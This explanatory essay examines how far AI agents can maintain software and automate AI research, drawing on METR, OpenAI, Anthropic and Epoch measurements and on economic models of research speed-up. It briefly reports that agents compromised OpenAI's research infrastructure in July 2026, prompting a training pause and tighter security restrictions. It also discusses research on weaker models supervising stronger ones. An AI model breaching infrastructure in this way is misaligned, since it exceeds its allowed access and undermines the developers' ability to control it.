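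METR rated its original tasks for "messiness", the features that make real work harder than a tidy exercise. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is out of date, but the gap between tidy and messy work has persisted.

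In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam (2026) compared the benchmark with figures from inside two AI companies. By Naam's calculation, the length of real task that AI completed 80% of the time was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly six to nine hours. Part of the gap may arise because task length is measured by how long a person takes, and employees who know their own code finish the same job faster than a newcomer would. The benchmark estimates are also partly inferred from the models' scores on other tests. These differences in measurement are unlikely to explain all of a thirtyfold gap.

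Even the models with the best benchmark scores can fall short on real jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models jobs taken from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that score highest on its index of benchmark results.

METR's new set includes some tasks that depend on judgement, such as one in which models had to design tests of AI that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, and METR placed it "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models are improving at this kind of work too, but METR has too few such tasks to measure how fast.

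### Experienced developers with and without AI

A benchmark measures what an agent can do alone. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a randomised trial in which METR tested whether AI helped people on real projects. The 16 participants worked on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve) that they had contributed to for about five years on average. They listed 246 jobs that needed doing anyway, such as repairing faults and adding features, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one.

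This design compares each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it, so differences in skill among developers matter much less. The developers could use any AI tools, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the trial was much better evidence against a large speed-up than for the exact size of the slowdown.

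Screen recordings help explain the result. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time writing requests, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than half of its suggestions. They knew their projects extremely well, so they had little to learn from it, and the projects had high standards that were often unwritten. A newcomer to the same code, or someone writing a small program from scratch, might well have benefited from the same tools.

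Their mistaken belief has lasted better than the slowdown. Experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool makes them faster or slower, so their estimates of how much it helps deserve some caution. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers estimated how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value, but METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was so large.

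METR later repeated the trial with newer tools. Its *Progress Report* (2026) suggests that recent models speed developers up materially, but METR no longer trusts this kind of trial to measure the size of the speedup.

One reason is that developers did not want to give up AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the jobs they expected AI to speed up. For example, a developer might have ten four-hour jobs, and AI would cut five of them to one hour and make no difference to the rest. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial, to be sure of having AI for them, the trial will show that AI saves no time. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggest.

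The other reason is that many developers now have several agents working at once. Suppose a developer takes an hour on each of three jobs, while agents working on them in parallel take two hours on each. Each job takes twice as long, but the agents finish all three in two hours instead of three. A trial that times individual jobs would record a slowdown even though the developer had become 50% more productive.

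METR is looking for alternatives, such as automatically analysing the records agents leave of their work. Those records show what an agent did, but somebody still has to estimate how long a person would have taken, or whether anyone would have done the work at all.

### Whether maintainers accept the code

Open-source projects have maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the main copy of the code. They judge changes more strictly than an automatic grader does, because they will have to maintain the code they merge.

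METR's follow-up to its time-horizon research found that agents score much worse when people judge all of their work. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from projects in the developer trial. The agent's code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge. The code often worked as intended, but it lacked adequate tests or documentation, or was badly written.

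A larger comparison used SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real faults in open-source projects and succeed if their repairs pass the project's tests. METR asked active maintainers to review the repairs and published the results in March 2026 as *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change). Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests.

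The result shows that a benchmark score can greatly overstate how much of an agent's work a project would keep, even when every task is real. It does not mean that half of the agents' work was worthless, because they had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise changes that are sent back. The agents also dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

Acceptance has its own limits as a measure. A maintainer judges a change when it arrives, and may not foresee that it will make the software harder to change two years later. Maintainers with too much to review may also accept changes they would otherwise reject.

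### From writing code to maintaining it

AI writes most of the new code at some companies, but that doesn't show that it can maintain software. A count of new code excludes existing code, and the count can rise in ways that make maintenance harder. Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in code output, for example, also means there is more code to maintain.

Agents suit some kinds of maintenance well. Programs depend on libraries, which are collections of code that other people wrote. When a library changes, somebody may have to make the same small correction in thousands of places. This is tedious for people, and existing tests can usually confirm that nothing else has changed. Speeding up a slow program also suits agents, because anyone can time it before and after. Paktechstan, the technology site that carried Faisal's article, also reports that OpenAI has built a "performance factory" where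 its Codex agents fix slowdowns in ChatGPT. Engineers could also measure the success of the 800 fixes that Claude made at Anthropic in one month.

Damage to a program's design is harder to count. Suppose an agent has to add refunds for gift cards to the online shop. It could adapt the existing refund code to handle both cases, or copy that code and change a few lines. The copy is quicker to make, it passes the same tests, and a busy reviewer may approve it. After several years of such choices, the shop has six slightly different versions of its refund rules. Each worked when an agent wrote it, but when the tax law changes, somebody has to find and correct all six.

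Graded practice does little to train a model out of this, since most graders check the code as soon as it is finished. A developer could instead grade a model on how easily the next ten changes go, but every practice attempt would then take far more compute. The harm can also take years to build up, as it did in Naur's compiler. Human programmers caused that harm, so agents should be judged on whether they damage a program faster or slower than people do.

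Reliability also matters more in maintenance than a 50% time horizon suggests. Suppose 98% of an agent's changes are sound and the rest introduce a fault that nobody notices. After 50 changes, the chance that the program has no such fault is only about 36%. If 99.9% are sound, the chance is about 95%. An agent can also find and repair old faults, so the number of faults in the long run depends on whether it removes them faster than it adds them.

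Faster programming might make some of this decay unimportant. People put up with badly structured programs because rewriting them takes years. If agents could rebuild the shop's refund system in a day, the company wouldn't need to preserve the old design. It could keep only the tests and a description of what the system should do. This is a serious possibility for small programs with clear requirements.

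It is harder with old systems, because the code is often the only full record of what they do. The shop may round refunds in an odd way because its accountants asked for it nine years ago, and another company's software may now rely on that. A rewrite based on the written description would remove the odd rounding, and every test would still pass if none covered it. Agents can search old messages and compare the two versions on years of past orders, which would catch many such cases but miss any that have not come up yet.

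A trial to test whether agents can maintain software would have to run long enough for damage to appear. One version would randomly assign similar real systems either to agents alone or to human teams. After two or three years, researchers would compare how often the systems failed and how much each new change cost. They would also have to record every time a person stepped in to rescue an agent. If changes kept getting slower and riskier in the agents' systems but not in the human teams' systems, the agents would be writing software but not maintaining it.

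Researchers could get a quicker answer by giving an agent an old version of a program and the requests that its real developers received over the next five years, one at a time and in the original order. The agent would have to build each change on its own earlier work, without knowing the later requests. Afterwards, programmers who had seen neither version could try to add the same feature to the agent's program and to the real one. The researchers would need programs that were not in the model's training data, since it might otherwise have learned how the real developers changed them.

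## Doing the research that improves AI

An agent that writes and maintains software perfectly could still be unable to make a better AI model, because AI research also involves deciding what to try, testing it fairly and working out what the result means.

Suppose a developer wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations. A researcher suspects that the current model has seen too few worked solutions in which somebody notices an error and corrects it. The obvious experiment is to train two small models in the same way, except that one gets extra solutions of this kind, and then compare them on new calculations. Somebody writes the code that collects the solutions and trains the models. The training runs for several days on a few hundred chips, and somebody has to restart it when it crashes. The model with the extra solutions scores two points higher. The improvement might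 be real, or it might come from chance or from test questions that ended up in the extra training data. The researcher then has to decide whether to repeat the experiment on a larger model, change it or give up the idea.

If an agent wrote the code instantly, all the other steps would remain, and the experiment would still take several days to run on the chips. Skill at choosing experiments also matters more when compute is scarce. For example, a team might have enough chips for 100 experiments a month, ten of which lead to an improvement. Faster coding wouldn't let the team run more than 100, but better choices could double the number that lead to an improvement.

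*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) divides the work roughly by job title. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them running, fix faults and build datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get compute. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), when AI was helping mostly with the engineers' work. AI is still strongest at that work, but it has begun to do some of the scientists' work too.

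### Choosing a question and designing an experiment

People still choose most of the research questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) sorted the output of its researchers' agents by phase of research and found that only a minimal fraction was high-level planning. Counting text understates planning, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

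There were signs of change by November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers discussed some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited those to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. "Helped" could mean anything from proposing an idea to tidying up one that a researcher already had. The researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", though one had "no confidence" that their own advantage in coming up with ideas would last.

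An idea also has to become an experiment that somebody can carry out. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of Epoch AI's test of AI models on its own work, which included planning research projects. The models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn these into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. In the calculation example, the equivalent mistake would be to cut both models off before they could finish the longest problems.

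### Building the experiment and running it

Agents do much more of the engineering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, The Rundown AI reports, success rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

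The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved inference code, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. Inference code is the software that runs a trained model and serves its answers to users. One likely reason is that an agent watching a training run has a limited number of things to look for and a few sensible responses. Inference code has to share chips and memory among many requests at once, and a change that speeds up one kind of request may slow down another.

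The rise in success from 23% to 46% could overstate or understate how much the models improved, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. They may have learnt to pick tasks that suit agents, which would raise the success rate even with the same model. They may also be handing over harder tasks because the agents are better, which would lower it. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, so both effects may be present.

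These results are also well below what benchmarks might suggest. GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a working week, yet OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of real research tasks lasting a few hours. Research also involves doing many such tasks in sequence. If each of three tasks had a 46% chance of success, independently of the others, an agent would complete all three without help only about 10% of the time. In practice, researchers step in to help, and OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July needed at least one intervention.

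Even so, agents have taken over some of the troubleshooting. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days. The company chose this example itself, but OpenAI has seen a broader change. Several of its teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

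OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The company also had far more compute by then, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

### Reading the result and deciding what to do next

GPT-6 Astra's low output limit led it to make a worse mistake when interpreting the results. It presented the runs that had ended without an answer as a key finding about the other models' abilities. No program had crashed, so an automatic test of the code would probably have missed the error, and somebody had to notice that the result was suspicious and ask why.

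Epoch's second round of tests, in November, found similar weaknesses in newer models. Hong reports that Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the grading criteria on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. Overrating their own work could make the other weaknesses worse, because an agent that rates its first attempt too highly may not try to improve on it.

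Epoch's staff study AI but don't build it, so these tasks only partly resemble the work inside an AI company. The test also gets harder as models improve. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step of its own work. Keeping such tasks would have raised the scores.

Anthropic has tested research judgement more directly. The company collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took a detour that delayed the work. It showed models the session up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best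 model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

The comparison favours the models, since Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On another 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% rates held generally, a model would beat the researcher more often than not only if researchers went wrong in over two-thirds of such decisions. The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because every model faced the same moments and the same kind of judge.

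Anthropic argues that weak judgement may not hold AI back very much, because ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. That is a reasonable account of much AI research, but routine work needs judgement too. GPT-6 Astra's mistake in the Epoch test, for example, was to misread an ordinary experiment.

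### Experiments in which AI improved AI software

In some experiments, an agent has gone round most of the cycle without a person choosing each step.

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the new version must pass the same correctness checks as the old one. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. People supplied the goal, the starting code and the checks. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't mean that its real training runs would become 52 times faster.

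Agents have also sped up the low-level programs, called kernels, that tell a chip how to carry out a model's arithmetic. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that a kernel Claude Fable wrote for a public benchmark ran 18.71 times as fast as an optimised version written with PyTorch, a standard AI programming library. Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 14.4 times and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 had reached 4.34. People supplied the task, the version to beat and the rules for a valid entry. The benefit to a model depends on how much it uses the kernel. If the kernel accounts for a fifth of the model's running time, making it 18.71 times faster makes the whole model only about 1.23 times faster.

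This success is surprising given the 75% failure rate on inference code at OpenAI, which can involve the same sort of low-level programming. The models and tasks were different, but the scoring may explain much of the gap. A kernel can be timed and its output checked against a known correct answer, while code for a working service has to fit into a large system and meet requirements that nobody has written a test for.

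The agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment of April 2026 had a more open problem, and they designed every experiment themselves. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to do. The researchers measured success as the share of a gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between these scores in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the humans' result would be a score of about 65%, and the agents' would be just over 79%. The agents worked around ten times as many hours as two people do in a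 normal week, but their compute cost only about $22.50 an hour.

People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases. This is a serious limitation, because AI research depends on using small experiments to predict the results of large ones. The final test of a new training method is how good the next big model is, and a developer can afford to run that test only occasionally. An agent can't test thousands of training methods on frontier models the way it can time thousands of changes to a kernel, so somebody has to judge which small results to trust.

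### Taking the people out

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) proposes measuring how automated a whole field is by how much its output would fall if all the people were removed. In farming, output would fall by 100%, because tractors and harvesters would sit idle.

A field reaches adequacy when removing the people would cut output by less than 100%, meaning that machines can make progress alone, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AI would cut output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where computers on a fixed budget win more games without human partners.

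For example, suppose an AI company would make 3% of its normal progress without its people and 50% without its AI. It would have passed adequacy but would be well short of parity. The two losses, 97% and 50%, add up to more than 100% because the people and the AI depend on each other.

Cotra thought in April 2026 that AI research was very close to adequacy but probably had not reached it. Cotra expected that agents left alone would probably get "catastrophically stuck", stopping progress within weeks, but would not have been very surprised if the milestone had already passed. Nobody would find out straight away, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely manage it.

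Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* later introduced a six-level index of how people and AI divide the work, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. By August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

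The index relies on Claude to rate Claude, which is an obvious weakness, though a consistent bias would distort the rise less than the level. The index also measures something different from Cotra's test. A company may supervise a task that agents could complete clumsily on their own, so a figure of zero for full autonomy does not rule out adequacy. Conversely, even if Claude led 90% of the work, progress would stop without people if agents could not do some essential part of the remaining 10%.

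Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI research is near adequacy but short of parity. Agents can now propose and run their own experiments on problems with a clear score, and with enough compute they would probably find some improvements without human help. Removing the agents would also slow progress. METR judged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI assistance probably explains most of a recent speed-up at the company. But AI companies made rapid progress before agents could do much research, and they could presumably return to something like that pace without them. If the people were removed instead, nobody would notice when an agent had mistaken a faulty setting for a discovery.

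### What is improving itself

Salvaggio's objection about the "self" in self-improvement applies to these experiments too, because writing a faster kernel did not change Claude Fable. Toner and colleagues point out that AI research also depends on people who raise money, hire staff, buy or rent hardware and manage it.

People can also stop the process. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August, OpenAI placed tighter security restrictions on Astra, and the chips allocated to models of that class fell by a further 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved other work onto the chips, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so research continued across the company as a whole.

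Even so, the improvement need not be slow. A company could speed up its research a great deal by having agents take over one step after another, even if no single system improves itself. The objection is more useful as a guide to what could hold the process back, such as a shortage of money, chips or human attention.

### Why experts read the same evidence differently

The CSET workshop brought together people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half. Of those with strong views, some expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, while others expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation proceeds.

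In the most dramatic scenario, AI does a growing share of the research and multiplies research productivity by 10, then 100, then 1,000. Parts that are hard to automate slow this growth only briefly, because faster progress soon makes it possible to automate them too. In a second scenario, research speeds up in the same way at first, but the acceleration fades because each round of research yields too little improvement to drive the next.

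Other participants expected people to remain central. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and these would limit how fast the research as a whole can go. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If nine-tenths of a job is automated, the remaining tenth limits how much faster the whole job can get done. Or, whenever AI takes over one task, researchers may find that further progress requires a new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make. The workshop report calls this the expanding pie. Research could move very fast in that case, but people would still be essential to it.

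Almost any current result is consistent with more than one of these views. At the time of the workshop, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and thought performance would jump once somebody built better ones. OpenAI's latest figures can also be read both ways. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and an optimist about automation could expect inference code to follow. A sceptic could reply that agents are mastering the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and that the remaining ones are different in kind.

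The disagreement is hard to resolve because, until research runs into a bottleneck, nobody can easily tell whether there is none or whether it lies further ahead. Toner and colleagues therefore doubt that new data will settle the question in advance, but they suggest watching how fast AI progresses from engineering to conducting experiments, then to coming up with ideas, and finally to setting the direction of a whole research programme. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two skills.

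They also suggest asking how many improvements AI would deserve first authorship for, how much compute goes to experiments AI designed, and whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do. On this view, Codex's contribution to the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra matters more than another rise in how much code it writes. Outsiders know too little about that contribution to judge it, and AI companies choose whether to publish such details. Clear evidence of progress on the top rungs might also appear only shortly before AI can do all the research.

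## From faster coding to faster AI progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor to Anthropic's codebase merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, but the company's models did not start improving eight times as fast. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, research needs compute as well as researchers, and some of the improvement in AI comes from training bigger models. AI progress therefore speeds up much less than coding does.

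The researcher speed-up is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now get done with it. At a speed-up of three, each researcher does three days' thinking, writing and talking in one day. This helps more than tripling the staff, because a larger team spends more time on coordination and often has the same idea twice. The overall speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities improve because AI helps with the research. It is smaller than the researcher speed-up but matters more for how soon better models arrive.

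### If coding is half the job

Suppose a researcher spends ten hours on a project, five of them coding. If an agent makes the coding eight times as fast, it takes about 38 minutes, and the researcher finishes the project about 1.8 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, even an agent that coded instantly could at most double the researcher's output.

This limit holds only if every project needs a fixed amount of code, but researchers work differently when code takes less time to write. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more ideas with AI. Somebody who once spent an afternoon working out which of four designs was best can now build all four and compare them. The extra code replaces some of the thinking, much as Moravec expected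 extra processing power to do.

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The Cobb-Douglas function is the most common one. For a researcher who writes code and does other work, it is

research = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. If β is 0.5, doubling both inputs doubles the research, while doubling only the code multiplies it by about 1.4. More code always helps, but each addition helps less than the one before, and there is no fixed ceiling.

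How realistic this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If coding takes 1% less time relative to other work, researchers use about σ% more code for each unit of other work. When σ is zero, extra code is useless without more of the other work, just as extra left shoes are useless without right ones. When σ is very high, one input can replace the other almost completely, like butter and margarine. The Cobb-Douglas function has an elasticity of exactly one, so researchers keep spending half their time coding however fast it gets. Below one, they shift time to other work as coding speeds up, and above one, they shift time to coding.

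### What eight times as much code implies

Nobody has measured σ for AI research, but Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that its value hardly affects how to interpret Anthropic's eightfold figure.

Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and that AI had not helped with anything else. Under Cobb-Douglas, the researcher speed-up is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8. For other elasticities Kwa used a more general formula:

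U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here U is the researcher speed-up, M is the rise in code output, and g is how many times more code a researcher produces in an hour of coding. Only M is known. Setting it to eight and β to 0.5 gives a value of g and of U for each elasticity:

| Elasticity (σ) | Code per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
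| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column barely changes because researchers can produce eight times as much code in two ways. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they must have cut their coding time from 50% to 17% of the day, so they must be coding 23 times as fast. That frees much of the day for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend 83% of the day coding and need to be only 4.8 times as fast. Their coding speeds up less in this case, but the extra code contributes more to their research.

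The agreement is partly luck. For small changes in σ around one, the proportional change in U is approximately

β(1−β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ−1)

The bracketed term is zero when M equals e², about 7.4. When M is 8, the term is only 0.08, so raising σ by one changes the researcher speed-up by about 2%. A company whose code output had risen fiftyfold could not draw such a firm conclusion.

Data on how fast people code would also be much less useful than data on how much code they produce. If Anthropic had reported only that its researchers wrote code eight times as fast per hour, the estimated speed-up would be 1.8, 2.8, or 4.5 for an elasticity of zero, one, or two, respectively.

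Kwa's calculation also helps test the simple limit. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, researchers could at most have doubled their other work by putting all the time they saved into it, so they would have had a use for at most twice as much code. They are writing eight times as much, so either the limit is not that strict or they are writing a lot of code they don't need.

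### Wordy, trivial and misdirected code

AI may help more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, which has to be right. Kwa made a version of the model in which the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If low-stakes code took half of all coding time before AI, people would now write it 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. For the shares of low-stakes code Kwa thought plausible, the researcher speed-up fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

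AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. METR's trial with experienced developers offers some evidence of this. Ten of them finished changes both with and without AI, and their changes were 1.22 to 2.57 times as long with AI (95% confidence interval). Dividing the eightfold rise by a rough central estimate of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, for which Kwa's model with two kinds of code gives a researcher speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1.

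Kwa doubts that AI's wordier code explains more than a factor of two in the growth of code output. Code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after that. If AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025, the switch from people to wordier models cannot explain much of the later rise. The argument is reasonable, but Redwood Research estimated at the time that AI wrote only about half the company's code, so further switching could still have inflated the later figures somewhat.

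Even concise code may do little for research. At METR, Kwa has seen people use AI to diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Nobody would have done these things by hand, but they are probably worth something. If AI makes such a task 25 times as fast, a sensible researcher will do it only if each hour it would have taken by hand is worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as an hour of ordinary coding.

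That reasoning fails if researchers don't spend their time sensibly. Coding with an agent can be fun, and managers may encourage it. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, although inexperience with the tools explains part of that. Anthropic also sells software, so some of the new code goes into products rather than research.

Several moderate corrections can add up to a large one. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains is close to worthless, the real increase is about 2.7-fold and the researcher speed-up is only 1.6. Kwa thinks only very large effects would bring the speed-up below two and estimates it at about 2.5, but some colleagues at METR disagree. Another correction raises the estimate, because AI surely helps with some of the reading, planning and analysis. If it makes that work even 1.3 times as fast, the original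 speed-up of 2.8 becomes 3.2.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers who work 2.8 times as fast still have to share the same chips. Kwa takes the next step from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who suggests that research progress depends on labour and compute in roughly these proportions:

overall speed-up = researcher speed-up^0.55 × growth in compute^0.45

Holding compute fixed isolates AI's contribution and makes the second term equal to one. A researcher speed-up of 2.83 then gives an overall speed-up of 1.77. Kwa's more cautious estimate of 2.5 gives about 1.7, and the pessimistic estimate of 1.6 gives 1.3.

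By the same formula, doubling the pace of progress takes a researcher speed-up of about 3.5, which Kwa thinks would require agents to do more than 90% of the coding. This explains how Anthropic could state in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress, when the median answer in a company survey the month before was that AI had multiplied staff output by four.

Compute also grows about threefold a year, by Kwa's estimate, which under Greenblatt's weights raises the total input to research by a factor of 1.6 each year. This increase is separate from the speed-up from AI, so a company whose chips and researchers are both becoming more productive moves faster than either gain alone would allow.

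Both weights are informed guesses. Using them also means assuming that more labour can partly make up for a shortage of compute, just as using Cobb-Douglas means assuming that code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. The best check would be to measure how fast a company's models are improving and work out how much of any change is due to AI.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR attempted this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models. Anthropic could decline individual data requests, and it dropped a planned check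 of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. A single benchmark is little use for tracking progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index avoids this problem with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. A model's expected score depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty,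 so models that never took the same tests can still be placed on one scale. According to the guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores over time before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

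METR's ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025 (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the error in each model's score, so it leaves out much of the uncertainty. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make its recent progress look too fast. Another is that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic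 does, so including them distorts the estimate of Anthropic's own trend.

METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from one to two, AI alone gives an overall speed-up of about 1.8. Kwa had reached the same figure months earlier from a count of lines of code, but both estimates are so uncertain that their agreement is only weak confirmation.

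Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could state where a redaction mattered to a conclusion,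 but readers have to trust its judgement about the redacted material.

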